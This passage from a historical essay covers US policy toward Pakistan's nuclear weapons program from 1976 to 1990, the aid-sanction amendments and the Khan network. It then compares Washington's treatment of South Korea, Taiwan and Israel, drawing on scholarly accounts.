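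Moscow was certainly stricter than Washington about what it sold, as its export rules after its experience with China show, but not obviously stricter once a client had started a program without Soviet help. In these cases it refused or delayed reactors and asked clients to sign the treaty. It does not seem to have cut off arms or protection to make a client stop, whereas Washington threatened South Korea with much harsher measures than Moscow used.

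Soviet clients also had fewer alternative suppliers. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers makes it easier for states to develop nuclear weapons, and that it played a key role in India's program. An East German government that disliked Soviet terms could not realistically buy a reactor from France, and Soviet troops on its territory discouraged it from trying. North Korea wanted Western technology but could not get it. Soviet strictness achieved much less where countries had a choice, as when Romania bought from Canada and Iraq bought from France. Much of the apparent difference between the two superpowers may therefore come from their clients' circumstances.

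The surviving evidence probably also makes Moscow look better than it was. Potter relied heavily on interviews with officials, and Szalontai and Radchenko often had to use Hungarian reports of what Soviet diplomats said. A diplomat explaining his government's policy to an ally would naturally mention the requests it had refused. Timerbaev, a former Soviet negotiator, wrote in 1999 that many of the documents, in Russia and elsewhere, were still secret. Historians know how Nixon came to accept Israel's bomb mainly because they can read Kissinger's memoranda. If Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in 1974, discussed India's test with his advisers in the same way, probably no outsider has seen the record.

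## Pakistan's bomb and the Afghan war, 1976–1990

Pakistan wanted American arms and money while it was building a bomb, but US laws were supposed to make Pakistan choose between the aid and the bomb. President Carter cut off aid under one of these laws in 1979. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan as its route for supplying the Afghan resistance, the mujahideen. President Reagan restored the aid in 1981, and it continued until 1990, when Pakistan had probably had the bomb for about three years.

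### The Symington and Glenn amendments

Senator Stuart Symington sponsored the first of these laws in 1976. IRmep, an advocacy group critical of American aid to Israel, quotes his explanation that a country seeking a nuclear weapons option could not expect the United States to "help underwrite that effort". The U.S. Congress' *International Security Assistance Act of 1977* (1977) contains a rewritten version of his amendment and a second one by Senator John Glenn:

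- The Symington amendment bars most economic and military aid to a country that supplies or receives equipment, materials or technology for enriching uranium. It makes an exception if the two countries have agreed to put the items under multilateral management when that is available, and the recipient has accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities and fuel.
- The Glenn amendment bars the same aid to a country that supplies or receives reprocessing equipment or technology, whether or not safeguards apply. It also bars aid to any country that sets off a nuclear explosive, unless the NPT recognizes that country as a nuclear-weapon state.

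A president could waive either ban. To waive Symington, he had to certify that ending aid would seriously harm vital American interests and that he had "reliable assurances" that the country would not develop nuclear weapons. To waive Glenn, he had to certify only that ending aid would seriously set back nonproliferation or endanger the common defense.

Neither amendment applied to Israel, apparently because both covered only transfers on or after 4 August 1977, when the Act became law. Israel's reprocessing plant was the kind of project the Glenn amendment targeted, but the French had helped build it more than a decade earlier. Israel also relied on plutonium, so it did not need to import an enrichment plant. The start date also exempted India, which had set off its nuclear explosive in 1974, but not Pakistan, which was still buying parts.

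It is uncertain whether Congress chose the date with Israel in mind, since new laws usually apply only to what happens after they pass. But the same Act reserved at least $785 million in security supporting assistance for Israel, about two-fifths of the worldwide total, so Congress did not expect its new rules to interrupt that aid.

In a lawsuit, IRmep (2016) claimed that every administration since Gerald Ford's had violated the two amendments by aiding Israel. Under the 1977 wording, the claim requires a transfer or a nuclear explosion after August 1977, and the flash of September 1979 is the obvious candidate. The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, would make the claim even harder to win. It covers only a country that "the President determines" has made or received such a transfer, so a president can avoid the ban by not making that determination.

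### From the 1979 cut-off to the 1981 waiver

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 suppliers from an enrichment company in the Netherlands, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again*. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Carter suspended aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after American officials discovered the plant. The legal ground was a violation of the Symington amendment, according to Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

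Officials soon stopped expecting the cut-off to work. Documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that by June the administration thought it had "reached a dead end" in South Asia and no longer believed it could reverse the work at Kahuta. It did not want to try an embargo, because of its security ties with Pakistan and worries about the country's stability. Officials now aimed to persuade Pakistan not to test a bomb or pass on the technology, and they were willing to lift the Symington sanctions in return.

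That October, Gerard Smith, an American ambassador working on nonproliferation, told Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, that Pakistan was "entering the valley of death" because India could destroy it. Shahi replied that the value of a nuclear capability was in having it, not in using it. Smith then asked European governments that gave aid to Pakistan to put pressure on it, but found little support.

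Afghanistan only partly explains why Washington tolerated Pakistan's nuclear program, because Carter's officials had given up on stopping enrichment six months before Soviet troops arrived. The invasion mainly changed their minds about aid. On 26 December 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter that security policy toward Pakistan could not "be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The next month Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Chinese leaders that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being.

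Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, thought Carter's offer of aid was "peanuts". Reagan offered $3.2 billion in economic and military aid and agreed to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. To make this legal, Congress waived the Symington amendment. According to the U.S. Code, the waiver ran from 29 December 1981 to 30 September 1987, though historians describe it as lasting five or six years.

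The special waiver was much easier to use than the ordinary one because the president had only to determine that aid to Pakistan was in the national interest. He no longer had to certify that he had reliable assurances about nuclear weapons, which would have been awkward given what American intelligence was reporting. Congress insisted that aid stop if Pakistan tested a bomb, but Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, would tell one senator only that the administration would "in all probability" cut it off after a test.

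The State Department's justification was that Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb if it had modern conventional arms and a close friendship with the United States. Its own intelligence bureau doubted this, and the bureau's analysts wrote in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program". In June they estimated that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, although Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test until 1983.

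### Vernon Walters and General Zia

In the spring of 1982 American officials found that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear explosives. The officials worried that Congress would find out and stop aid to Pakistan. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia in secret.

On 4 July Walters told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistan had sent designs for weapon components to purchasing agents in several countries for manufacture there. Zia denied having a weapons program and promised not to "embarrass" the United States. The next day he conceded in conversation that the information must be right, but in his written reply to Reagan he called it a "total fabrication". Walters reported that unless Zia was ignorant of what his people were doing, he was a "superb and patriotic liar", but thought Zia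 had got the message.

He had not, or had chosen to ignore it. American intelligence kept detecting purchases, and in October Walters returned with drawings of weapon designs that showed Chinese influence and warned Zia that the aid was in grave jeopardy. Zia suggested that Pakistan's enemies had made up the information, and gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a weapon.

At the same meeting Zia asked for an advanced radar warning receiver for his F-16s. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, advised against supplying it, because Pakistan was likely to let China examine it. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, wanted to meet the request. Some CIA analysts supported him, arguing that a refusal would cost Washington the leverage that had got Walters in to see Zia. Pakistan got the receiver. By the analysts' reasoning, arms sales gave the United States influence over Pakistan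 only as long as it kept delivering.

In November, Shultz wrote to Reagan that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". His options included cutting off aid if the purchases continued, but he leaned towards a warning.

### Reagan's limits

Zia visited Washington in December 1982, and Reagan told him what Pakistan must not do if it wanted to keep American aid. It must not:

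- assemble or test a nuclear device
- transfer the technology for one
- violate international safeguards
- reprocess used fuel outside safeguards

The obvious omission was enrichment, Pakistan's main route to a bomb. In the summer of 1984 the State and Defense Departments and other agencies reviewed the policy. Intelligence suggested that Pakistan would soon be able to stockpile weapons, and the CIA's warning officer thought India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants before then. Zia had recently told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above five percent, the top of the usual range for reactor fuel, and officials wanted this in writing.

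US officials could not agree on what penalty to threaten if Pakistan crossed the line. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) describes several proposed wordings. The Pentagon wanted Reagan to warn that crossing the line would have "the gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid. He argued that anything vaguer would mislead Zia into thinking he could stockpile weapons and still receive aid, which Congress would never allow.

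Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 was closer to the Pentagon's version. He wrote that enrichment above five percent "would have the same significance" as the actions he had discussed with Zia in person, and the same implications for the security relationship. A careful reader would have seen a threat in this, but Reagan did not write that he would cut off aid, and the notes for the ambassador delivering the letter mentioned no penalty either.

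Zia replied in November without mentioning the five percent enrichment limit. He wrote that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and again promised not to embarrass Reagan's administration. National Security Council staff were disappointed and wanted to press him further. Some officials considered delaying a sale of Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, but in March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply 500 of them.

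Kahuta was also not under safeguards, so nobody outside the program could check whether Pakistan was staying below the five percent limit. Even if Pakistan had stayed below it, it would still have had a working enrichment plant that it could later adapt to make weapons material.

In June 1986 Adelman reported to the White House that Pakistan had crossed the line and was now enriching uranium to a level high enough for one or more nuclear devices. Zia "has lied to us again", he wrote, and would conclude that he could "lie to us with impunity" if he faced no consequences. Adelman wanted to make Zia choose between the aid and the enrichment. When Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, came to Washington in July, the State Department's briefing book included nothing that blunt. Junejo publicly repeated the promise to keep enrichment below five percent.

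By August 1987 American officials had information that Kahuta had enriched uranium to more than 90 percent. Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at the State Department, raised this with Zia, who laughed it off and said the United States would have to take his word.

American officials' messages to each other suggest that in practice they were enforcing a different rule. In the spring of 1987 Richard Murphy, the assistant secretary of state for the region, warned Shultz that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". Enrichment to weapons grade did not cross that threshold as long as it stayed secret, but a test would have. This was much like Nixon's understanding with Golda Meir. Senator Glenn had compared Pakistan to Israel during a visit in November 1984, when he told the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy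 Commission that the country, like Israel, was developing weapons but "stopping short of testing".

### The Pressler and Solarz amendments

Congress also doubted Zia's word. In 1985 Glenn and others tried to make aid conditional on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. Reagan could hardly have certified that, and the White House backed a weaker version from Senator Larry Pressler. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

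Representative Stephen Solarz's amendment of the same year was a response to a smuggling case. In mid-1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to take home 50 krytrons, high-speed switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He made a plea bargain, and the government simply deported him. The State Department denied treating him leniently, but Arch Turrentine, an arms control agency official, thought some people at the department may have been reluctant to push hard "for fear of upsetting US-Pakistani relations".

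By the end of 1985 four amendments could stop aid to Pakistan:

| Amendment | What stopped aid | How the president could continue it |
|---|---|---|
| Symington | Supplying or receiving enrichment technology without full safeguards | From 1981, by determining that aid to Pakistan was in the national interest |
| Glenn | Supplying or receiving reprocessing technology, or setting off a nuclear explosive | By certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger the common defense |
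| Pressler | The lack of a yearly certificate that Pakistan had no device and that aid reduced the risk | Only by signing the certificate |
| Solarz | Illegally exporting, or trying to export, American goods that would contribute significantly to making a device | By the same certificate as under Glenn |

Pressler's amendment was the only one of the four written just for Pakistan, and in one respect it was the strictest. It stopped aid unless the president certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, whereas the Solarz amendment let aid continue until he found a violation. But the White House had made sure that Reagan could sign the certification for several years, since it covered only possession.

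### The Pervez case

In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani businessman who was trying to buy maraging steel from the American company Carpenter Technology. This very strong steel is well suited to gas centrifuges. He also wanted beryllium, a metal used in a bomb's neutron source. Pervez was acting for a company run by Inam ul-Haq, a retired brigadier. American officials already thought the company was buying for Khan's laboratory.

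The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reports that Adelman's agency quickly concluded that the case met every condition in the Solarz amendment. Pervez had attempted an illegal export on behalf of his government, and the steel would contribute significantly to a weapons program.

State Department lawyers said it was too early to decide. They wanted to see papers Canadian authorities had seized and hear recordings of Pervez talking to undercover agents. They also argued that a finding by the president could prejudice the trial. Solarz objected that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, without waiting for a conviction.

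The State Department also had a reason to delay that was unrelated to the trial. In notes for a briefing to Congress, its officials warned against weakening Reagan's position in talks with the Soviets on Afghanistan, which were "at a critical stage". If Moscow doubted that the United States and Pakistan could work together, it would have less reason to settle.

Adelman feared that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law. He wanted Reagan to cut off aid under the Solarz amendment and then offer to restore it if Pakistan stopped its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above five percent. He argued that Pakistan had already crossed one presidential red line and that Reagan's credibility would suffer further if nothing happened. He added that the special waiver of the Symington amendment would expire on 30 September, and Congress was unlikely to renew it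 for a president who ignored the Solarz amendment.

Some members of Congress wanted to suspend aid at once, but Representative James Leach preferred a partial cut. He objected that the amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a national security waiver was "virtually inevitable".

Armacost flew to Pakistan in early August. Zia denied any connection with Pervez and complained of a conspiracy to wreck relations. He said the steel had twenty or more possible uses. Armacost replied that the only apparent use for that grade was in a centrifuge. Zia agreed to tighten Pakistan's procurement rules, but three weeks later the American embassy was still waiting to see the new rules.

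Armacost also told Zia that, before the arrest, the State Department had alerted Pakistan to an issue it needed to address urgently. Zia replied, "I understand the idea of warning." Some journalists have alleged that American officials tipped off the Pakistanis, and Inam did leave the United States just in time. The exchange is consistent with a tip-off, but also with an ordinary diplomatic complaint about smuggling. The alerts were still secret when the Archive published its documents.

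In November Shultz recommended that Reagan certify under the Pressler amendment. Adelman advised Reagan to wait, since aid deliveries would not restart until December anyway. He also advised invoking the Solarz amendment and leaving the waiver undecided until January, arguing that the uncertainty would give Zia a reason to act.

On 17 December a jury found Pervez guilty on five of eight counts, including conspiracy but not bribery. The same day Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. He argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade it from getting one.

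Twelve days later, Morton Abramowitz, the State Department's intelligence chief, refuted the idea that Pervez had been acting on his own. He wrote in a memorandum that Pakistan's procurement network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding." This left no factual argument against applying the law.

Reagan applied the law on 15 January 1988 and waived it in the same decision. He said a cut-off would harm American strategic interests and was unlikely to achieve what the law's sponsors wanted. The White House added that Pakistan had promised to tighten its procurement rules and still honored "crucial nonproliferation criteria", but did not mention that Pakistan had broken the one on enrichment. Pervez later won a new trial, did not contest the beryllium charge, and left prison in April 1990.

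Washington would probably have lost very little by following Adelman's proposal, because he was asking Reagan to use the waiver as leverage, not to abandon Pakistan. Reagan granted the waiver in return for only a promise about Pakistani purchases in the United States, which did nothing about the uranium Pakistan was already enriching.

### The yearly certificates and the refusal of 1990

Reagan signed his first certificate under the Pressler amendment in the autumn of 1986, although the evidence was already uncomfortable. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on a source's unconfirmed claim that Pakistan had produced an atomic weapon with Chinese help. In its briefing book for Junejo's visit, the State Department estimated that Kahuta could produce enough material for several devices a year, but assessed that Pakistan "does not possess a device".

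Both could be true if "possess" meant having a finished bomb. A government could then have the uranium, the design and perhaps all the parts without possessing a device, as long as nobody had assembled one. American officials had rejected this reasoning in 1968, when Paul Warnke told Yitzhak Rabin that having the components was enough, but now it was useful to them. According to the Wilson Center, they also feared that if they asked Zia too many questions, a truthful answer would make it impossible to certify.

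Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, later said that Pakistan had the bomb by 1987. If so, at least one or two of the later certificates were false in substance, even if their wording made them technically true.

Congress grew less patient and let the special Symington waiver lapse at the end of September 1987, which stopped new aid commitments for almost three months. Reagan had asked for six more years, but Congress renewed the waiver only until April 1990.

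Soviet troops completed their withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1989. When Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister, visited Washington that year, officials told her that the 1989 certificate would be the last. President George H. W. Bush was still willing to waive the Symington amendment, and on 28 March 1990 he determined that aid to Pakistan was in the national interest for another year, according to the U.S. Code. That October he did not sign the Pressler certificate, and the aid stopped. Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16s that the United States could no longer deliver, and they were still undelivered in 1995, according to a speech in that year's Congressional Record.

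Bush probably refused to certify because officials stopped giving Pakistan the benefit of the doubt once they no longer needed its help. The timing broadly fits, since the intelligence had been incriminating for years and he refused only after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. But the end of the war may not fully explain the refusal, because he had certified once since the withdrawal. The evidence may also have become harder to explain away by 1990.

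### Could pressure have worked?

Adelman thought Zia would give up weapons-grade enrichment if he had to choose between that and American aid. CIA analysts disagreed, judging in September 1985 that Zia and the Pakistani public were deeply committed to a nuclear capability as protection against India. If Washington cut off aid, they expected Zia to reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb. They thought he might even fall from power, because he had staked so much on his ties to the United States. British and Australian diplomats suggested in 1986 that Pakistan would respond to a cut-off by seeking an accommodation over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow.

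The CIA was probably right that no amount of aid would have persuaded Pakistan to give up its whole nuclear program. The prediction about Afghanistan is weaker, because the same analysts reported that Zia wanted aid to keep reaching the insurgents to stop the Soviets from consolidating their hold on a neighboring country. He would have hurt his own interests by carrying out the threat, and American officials could have given this more weight.

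The two actual cut-offs don't settle the argument. Carter's failed, but he had little aid to withhold, and he began looking for a compromise within two months. Bush withheld a great deal in 1990, but Pakistan already had the bomb. The best time to press was between 1982 and 1985, when Zia badly wanted the F-16s and Kahuta had not yet made enough material for a weapon. Reagan sent letters and envoys during those years but did not cut off aid. The lapse of the waiver in late 1987 came nearest to Adelman's idea. Pakistan did not abandon the Afghan resistance in response, but everyone expected Congress to renew the aid.

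From the late 1970s, American diplomats tried to stop Pakistan's suppliers by asking other governments to block sales of centrifuge parts and other equipment. Officials believed this could delay the program or set it back. The campaign supports Rabinowitz and Miller's argument that the United States made a real effort, but it had exceptions. The Arms Control Association reports dozens of American protests to Turkey over shipments of electrical components to Pakistan. Washington would not officially acknowledge Turkey's role, because doing so would have required it to cut off military aid to a NATO ally.

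American intelligence watched the program closely and officials complained about it constantly, so "blind eye", Leonard Weiss's term for what he considers a deliberate policy, is not quite right. Weiss, who wrote the Arms Control Association's account, had been on Glenn's side of the argument as a Senate aide. In 1984 the ambassador in Islamabad, Dean Hinton, praised the CIA's station chief for his work on the program, but added that he would sleep better if the chief's people found out less. Pakistan is a clearer case of tolerance than Israel, because Reagan's arms control director repeatedly told him how to apply pressure, and existing laws would have imposed it automatically.

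### China's help

Pakistan had a second patron in China. The two countries had grown close after the Sino-Indian war of 1962, and China supplied Pakistan during an American arms embargo in the 1960s. By June 1982 the CIA had evidence, apparently from British intelligence, that China had given Pakistan "significant" help in designing a nuclear weapon.

The Arms Control Association dates the transfer of a Chinese bomb design to 1983, but Pakistan must have received at least part of it earlier, because Walters showed Zia drawings with Chinese features in October 1982. The design was especially valuable to Pakistan because China had already tested it and Pakistan had promised not to test. By 1985, Energy Department experts seem to have believed that Pakistan could be highly confident that its weapon would work without a nuclear test.

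The evidence that China also supplied material is thinner. In a written account that the Washington Post reported in 2009, Khan claimed that China gave Pakistan about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, which would be two IAEA significant quantities. Khan had been in disgrace since 2004 and had good reason to show that governments also traded in nuclear materials and technology, so his account needs support from other sources. If it is true, Pakistan could have had material for a bomb well before Kahuta produced any.

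China had not yet joined the NPT, so Article I did not forbid this help. Moscow had refused to give China a sample bomb in 1959, and within about twenty-five years China was giving a bomb design to its own client, Pakistan.

In January 1980, Brown told Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside. Deng said that China opposed Pakistan's program, but suggested that the Americans "not mention" it in their talks with Pakistan. He may have meant this as sound advice about an ally both countries needed against the Soviet Union, but it also protected a program that China was helping or was about to help. Deng did not need to deceive American officials, who had already decided on much the same approach.

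The United States and China were on the same side rather than competing for Pakistan, and each had its own reason to leave the program alone. China's help also made American threats less effective, though not useless. China could give Pakistan a bomb design, but it had no equivalent of the F-16 and was not offering $3.2 billion.

### The tests of 1998 and Khan's customers

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed before the end of the month. The ban on testing had been the one limit that Pakistan clearly kept while it was receiving American aid. By 1998 the United States had little left to withhold, although India's tests would have put any Pakistani government under great pressure to respond.

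The tests triggered Glenn amendment sanctions against both countries, but Congress soon began to undo them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, Congress first exempted agricultural programs. In October it allowed the president to waive several of the sanctions for a year, which he did on 1 December. It later let him waive those sanctions and the Pressler amendment indefinitely.

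Khan's exports did more damage outside South Asia. He had built a network of companies and middlemen to supply Kahuta, and he used it to sell to other governments:

- Iran was probably the first customer. It bought centrifuges around 1987, sent scientists to Pakistan for training in 1988, and later received designs for a more advanced model.
- North Korea had been selling missiles to Pakistan for cash. When Pakistan ran short of foreign currency around 1996, it is thought to have paid with centrifuges instead. American intelligence knew of at least 13 visits by Khan.
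- Libya began dealing with the network in the early 1990s. In October 2003 the authorities in Italy seized parts for 1,000 centrifuges from a German ship on its way to Tripoli. Libya then gave up its program, and investigators learned that it had also received an early Pakistani bomb design of Chinese origin.

The sale to North Korea undid some of Moscow's caution, because it provided the enrichment technology that the Soviet Union had never supplied.

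Accounts differ on how much the Pakistani government knew. In 2004 Khan signed a confession to helping all three countries. Pakistani journalists who attended an official briefing said he had blamed two associates of Bhutto for pressing him to sell, and had claimed that army chiefs approved the dealings with Iran and North Korea. Pervez Musharraf, the general who then ruled Pakistan, said the government had not known. But some shipments traveled on official cargo planes, and in 1999 the government published an advertisement that listed gas centrifuges for sale. Khan may well have exaggerated to protect himself, but it is hard to believe he did all this alone.

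American tolerance was only one cause of these sales. European companies sold Khan much of what he needed, and the deals with North Korea and Libya came mostly or entirely after Washington had cut off aid. American tolerance is harder to excuse in the case of the sale to Iran, which took place around the time of the Pervez case, when Reagan had both leverage over Pakistan and a red line against transferring weapons technology. Glenn had been warning publicly that Pakistani technology could reach Iran, and Shultz had warned Reagan in 1982 that it might go to "unstable Arab countries".

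Zia had apparently seen the danger too. In October 1982 he told Walters that agents from a country he did not name had tried to sell King Fahd of Saudi Arabia a nuclear device for $250 million. Zia said he had advised the king not to touch the offer with a barge pole.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan. It lifted the nuclear sanctions and began a new multibillion-dollar aid program. Musharraf pardoned Khan, put him under house arrest, and refused to let foreign investigators question him. By January 2011 the house arrest had ended and nobody from the network was in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Down the nuclear rabbit hole* (2011).

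## Why Washington stopped South Korea and Taiwan but not Israel and Pakistan

Nixon reached an understanding with Golda Meir over Israel's nuclear program in 1969, and Reagan waived sanctions on Pakistan in 1981. Between those years, the United States made South Korea cancel the purchase of a plutonium plant and made Taiwan dismantle one. All four governments were friendly to Washington, had dangerous neighbors and wanted American arms. Scholars have offered several explanations for why Washington treated them differently.

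### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee began a weapons program in the early 1970s because he doubted that the United States would keep protecting South Korea. In 1971 Nixon had withdrawn one of the two American divisions there, about 20,000 soldiers, over Park's objections. To make plutonium, Park's officials tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, of the type India had used.

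After India's test in May 1974, American officials looked more closely at which other countries were buying nuclear equipment. By the end of the year, the embassy in Seoul had concluded that South Korea was in the early stages of a weapons program, which officials thought might take ten years. South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in April 1975, under American and Canadian pressure. The treaty still let members own reprocessing plants under safeguards, and President Park Chung-hee kept his contract to buy one from France. In June 1975, weeks after South Vietnam fell, he said publicly that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

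That summer American diplomats began asking South Korea to cancel the plant, and it refused. According to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008), the United States then threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops there if Park gave way. The diplomats also warned that the wider relationship was at stake. South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976. In May the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, repeated the warning to his South Korean counterpart, which suggests that officials were not sure the matter was closed.

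They were right to be careful. Some research continued, and President Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops, which he later shelved, gave Park a new reason to want a bomb. Park's intelligence chief killed him in October 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, who then seized power and needed American support, shut down most of what remained. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

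The United States still offers South Korea security commitments in return for its nuclear restraint. In April 2023 it promised closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments near Korea, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would do without its own nuclear weapons. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, see this as an example of Washington having to "pay more" for the same result.

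### Taiwan's two attempts

Taiwan's government began planning a bomb after China tested one in 1964. Canada sold it a heavy-water research reactor, which started up in 1973. Taiwan also looked abroad for a reprocessing plant, but the United States discouraged the sellers, so Taiwan began building a small reprocessing laboratory of its own. It had ratified the NPT in 1970, and inspectors kept visiting even after it lost its seat at the United Nations to Beijing.

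In 1976 inspectors found discrepancies in Taiwan's records, and American newspapers reported that it was secretly reprocessing fuel. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that September that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. Washington nevertheless sent experts to inspect the sites in early 1977, then demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, shut down the reactor temporarily and give up any work that could lead to weapons material. Taiwan, which got its power reactors and most of its arms from the United States, agreed.

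In 1979 the United States gave Taiwan a stronger motive to try again by recognizing the government in Beijing and giving notice that it would end its defense treaty with Taiwan. During the 1980s Taiwanese scientists quietly resumed work on reprocessing and weapon design. One of them, Chang Hsien-yi, was deputy director of the nuclear research institute and had been passing information to the CIA for several years. In January 1988 the CIA helped him and his family leave for the United States.

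Chiang, by then president, died within days of Chang's departure. American officials took Chang's evidence to the new president, Lee Teng-hui, and insisted that he end the program. Taiwan shut down the reactor for good and dismantled the reprocessing equipment, this time with Americans watching.

Good intelligence helped, but it cannot be the main reason Taiwan stopped and Pakistan did not, because the enrichment figures American officials collected on Pakistan in the 1980s were at least as damning as anything Chang brought with him.

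### What the patron needs from the client

Narang's explanation starts from the client's usefulness to a major power. His *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) describes four ways to pursue a bomb: sprinting for it openly, hiding the work, hedging by keeping the option open, and sheltered pursuit, which means building it under a major power's protection. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of his later book, quotes his condition for sheltered pursuit, which is that the major power must find the client useful for "other domestic or geopolitical reasons that override nonproliferation concerns".

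Both the start and the end of Pakistan's protection fit this very well. A 2024 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes sheltered pursuit as temporary protection that gives a vulnerable state time to work on its nuclear program. It lists Israel, Pakistan and North Korea as the three states that used it. Pakistan's protection began with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and ended soon after the Soviet army withdrew.

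South Korea and Taiwan had become less useful to Washington by the time it pressed them to give up their nuclear programs. South Korea had about 50,000 troops in Vietnam at the height of the war, but the last of them left in 1973. Taiwan had provided bases and listening posts close to China, but from 1971 the United States was seeking better relations with China itself.

A client's general importance is a poor guide to whether Washington will tolerate its nuclear program. A client is protected when it can take away something the patron wants. The United States kept about 40,000 soldiers in South Korea in 1976, so it plainly thought the country mattered, but Park could not use this against Washington because he could hardly threaten to stop defending his own border. General Zia, by contrast, could threaten to close the supply route to Afghanistan, or let the Americans imagine that he might.

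Israel fits Narang's condition less easily. In 1969 its government provided nothing as urgent as Pakistan's supply route, but it had supporters in the United States who would have punished Nixon politically for withholding the Phantom jets. The condition covers this because it includes domestic reasons, though if any reason for going easy on a client counts as need, no case could disprove the theory.

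A reviewer of *Seeking the Bomb* in a Pakistani journal objects to putting Pakistan in the same category as Israel, because the United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan. The reviewer also argues that sanctions could not have stopped a country that felt its existence was at risk. The first objection has some merit. The United States has sheltered Israel since 1969, while it cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 and again in 1990. But both cut-offs fell outside the years when Washington needed Pakistan most, as Narang's account would predict.

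### Dependence and the threat of abandonment

Other scholars look at what the client stands to lose. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy argues that to keep an ally from building a bomb, a patron may have to threaten to abandon it militarily as well as guarantee its security. This challenges a common view that the guarantee is enough.

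Lanoszka's *Atomic assurance* (2018) compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with shorter studies of five other countries, including Taiwan. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, he finds that American coercion mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States was more effective at halting or reversing a program. He also thinks that American conventional forces in an ally's own region do the most to reassure it.

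South Korea fits both explanations, since Washington threatened the reactor and the wider alliance at about the same time. The threat to the reactor was probably more credible, because Washington could hold up fuel without leaving South Korea open to attack, whereas abandoning the country would also have damaged American interests in Japan. Later events also support Lanoszka's argument about reassurance. Park's doubts grew when American troops left or seemed about to, and Taiwan resumed work on a bomb after it lost its defense treaty with the United States.

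In *Stopping the Bomb* (discussed in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions works best on states that rely heavily on the United States. He adds that many of these states never start a nuclear program because they can see how much sanctions would hurt them. Sanctions look less effective than they are because Washington has to impose them mostly on governments that have already decided to put up with them.

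Dependence on the United States doesn't by itself explain which programs Washington stopped. Israel relied on American aircraft in 1969, but Nixon never threatened to withhold them. Pakistan also badly wanted the weapons Reagan was selling. A client's dependence determines how much pressure its patron could apply, but the patron must also want to apply it.

### Timing and the neighbors' reaction

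A program is easiest to stop before the client has built anything. South Korea had only a contract for its reprocessing plant when the Americans stepped in, while Israel probably had a finished device by the time Nixon took office. It became too late to stop Israel and Pakistan largely because Washington let earlier chances pass, since it had found out about both programs early enough to act. American officials understood the purpose of Israel's Dimona reactor in December 1960, about seven years before Israel's first device. They discovered Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in time to cut off aid in 1979, before the plant had produced enough material for a bomb. Even a program that was well under way could be stopped, as Washington showed in 1988 when it shut down Taiwan's after the reactor there had run for fifteen years.

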